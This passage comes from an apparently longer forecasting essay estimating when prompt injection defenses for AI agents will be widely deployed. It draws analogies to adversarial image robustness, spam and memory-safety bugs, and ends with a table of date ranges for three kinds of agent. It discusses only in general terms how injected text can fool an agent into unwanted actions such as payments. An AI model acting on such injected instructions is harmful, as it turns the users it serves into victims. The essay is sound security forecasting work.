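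Progress since then has been slow. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised the best accuracy under attack from 71 to 74 percent. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28 percent for the most robust model on a public leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024. That model classifies 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 99.5 percent for the best ordinary classifier. If defenses inside language models progressed at this rate, they would still be unreliable in 2035.

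More computing power won't be enough to stop prompt injection. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, with existing methods, image classifiers would need about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time to match people at labeling pictures altered by an attacker. Even people would score only about 90 percent, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. Email agents have a similar limit when they can't verify what a sender claims.

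*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models are harder to defend than image classifiers, partly because companies change them without notice, so researchers can't easily reproduce each other's results. Its argument that people still find better attacks than programs do is now out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human testers by a wide margin.

The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because an agent acts through ordinary software, which can block a payment even after an injection has fooled the model. A classifier's only output is its label, so a defense has to get the label right.

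**Spam and phishing.** On January 24, 2004, Bill Gates told the World Economic Forum that "two years from now, spam will be solved." According to CRN's *Bill Gates' Spam Prediction Misses Target*, he was counting on a way to verify senders and on small charges for sending email. By TechSpot's figures, people received 10.8 trillion spam messages and 10.5 trillion legitimate ones in 2007. According to Cluley's *Microsoft admits Bill Gates was wrong*, Microsoft later reported that spam made up 97 percent of all email. The two figures differ so much that they probably count different things, but both put spam at more than half of email, so the problem had not been solved.

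EmailCloud's *2004* puts spam at roughly 45 to 50 percent of email today, and says filters remove nearly all of it before anyone sees it. It credits 20 years of small improvements for this. That gradual progress is a realistic model for prompt injection defenses, but a missed injection can do more harm than ordinary spam. A spam message that gets past the filter wastes a few seconds, while a single phishing email, which tricks someone into revealing a password, can empty a bank account. An injection that reaches an agent with a payment card is more like phishing.

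**Memory errors.** Security experts first publicly discussed memory errors, which include buffer overflows, in 1972, and the Morris worm used one to disrupt the internet in 1988. About 47 years after that first discussion, memory errors still made up 76 percent of the vulnerabilities in Android, Google's phone system. Google then wrote more of its new code in languages that prevent such errors, and the share fell to 24 percent in six years (Google, 2024). It fell below 20 percent in 2025 (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*).

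The memory-flaw share can fall just because other flaws become more common, but Vander Stoep also compares the number of memory flaws per line of code. Android's C and C++ code had about 1,000 per million lines. In roughly 5 million lines of Rust, the main replacement for those older languages, Google had found one potential memory flaw, which it fixed before release.

If prompt injection also took the full 53 years to solve, it would end in 2075. The last six of those years are more encouraging, because Google got most of the benefit by writing new code differently, without first replacing the old code. Developers rewrite agents much more often than operating systems, so a safe design could spread quickly once it exists.

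All three problems lasted longer than it took for the web attacks to get a first platform defense, and only memory errors got a structural fix. These cases are biased in the opposite direction, since they are well known partly because they lasted so long. They are still a reason to allow for much later dates than those based on the web record, particularly for defenses that depend on the model's own judgment.

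### Research done by AI

People did the research behind all of these timelines, but AI is beginning to take over such work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on November 10, forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This roughly means AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

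Lifland and colleagues' main evidence comes from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from these figures that AI has already sped up progress by a factor of 1.7.

Suppose research on prompt injection also went 1.7 times as fast from now on. On the XSS timeline, the 4.4 years remaining until the first platform defense would shrink to 2.6, which would move the date from May 2031 to July 2029. On the CSRF timeline, the date would move from March 2029 to April 2028.

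Faster research would bring wide deployment forward by less, because it doesn't make a bank replace its assistant sooner. The forecast based on CSRF is February 2039, about 12.2 years away. If half of that time is research and half is adoption, faster research would shorten the wait to 9.7 years, moving the date only to August 2036.

The factor of 1.7 is uncertain. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, says METR's main estimate of total acceleration was 1.9 times, but other assumptions about the difficulty of test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A factor of 1.1 would hardly change the web dates. METR also removed from its public report the evidence that growth in computing power couldn't explain the acceleration.

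The forecasters' record is another reason for caution. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines "haven't changed much". Less than three months later, those timelines changed sharply. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in an earlier scenario from the group, a figure they later revised to about 75 percent.

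Even a large speed-up may not carry over to security. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of research on attacks and defenses could bring no meaningful progress, partly because nobody can reliably measure how good a defense is. AI systems doing this research would have the same difficulty, though they could test far more attacks. Attackers will also have better models. The clearest gains should therefore come in engineering whose results a program can check, such as adding source labels to thousands of existing tools or proving that a policy has no gaps.

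### Ranges for three kinds of agent

The table groups agents by what they are allowed to do, because a single date would hide large differences between them. The ranges are based on the web dates, adjusted for central updates, faster research and the lack of a structural fix. The probabilities are judgments rather than the output of a formula.

| Kind of agent | What would count as wide deployment | Likely range | Chance of falling in it | Sooner | Later or never |
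|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant that asks before it acts | All leading vendors resist attacks well enough that ordinary users rarely suffer harm | 2029–2033 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Narrow agent with a fixed set of actions | Most run on software that stops outside text from adding actions | 2030–2038 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| General agent that acts unattended in email, payment and other accounts | Most have a protection that holds against repeated attempts | 2032–2047 | 45% | 15% | 40% |

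Hosted assistants have the easiest standard to meet, close to the one email reached with spam. Their range runs from April 2028 (the CSRF date with faster research) to May 2031 (the XSS date without it), plus one to two years for slower vendors to catch up. On the web, almost ten years passed between Rails's default and OWASP's finding that CSRF had become uncommon, but a vendor can update a hosted assistant within weeks. Traders in the Manifold market on Carlini's question were more hopeful, but the question covered only when a resistant model would exist, which could be long before most people used one.

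Narrow agents already have a suitable design, so their forecast range depends mainly on toolkit makers and the businesses that build the agents. The range is based on toolkits adopting strict defaults between 2028 and late 2031, and most agents following two to six years later. Willison was more optimistic about one part of the problem, predicting in January 2026 that developers would solve sandboxing within a year, according to sahilds1 (2026), in *Link*. He also predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security in the same period, which would probably speed up adoption.

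The range for general agents runs from 2032 to 2047. The early end is July 2029, the XSS date with faster research, plus three years for vendors to accept a less convenient product. The late end is 2037, the CSRF date for a browser defense, plus ten years for adoption. The forecast gives a 40 percent chance that a fix comes after 2047 or never. This is more than twice the 17 percent from the elapsed-time rule, because there may be no fix for tasks in which an agent has to act on claims it can't check.

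The 15 percent chance of a date before 2032 depends almost entirely on automated research. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, automated researchers could work through many years' worth of defensive designs before the end of the decade. Vendors would still have to persuade customers to accept an agent that sometimes refuses to act on what it has read.
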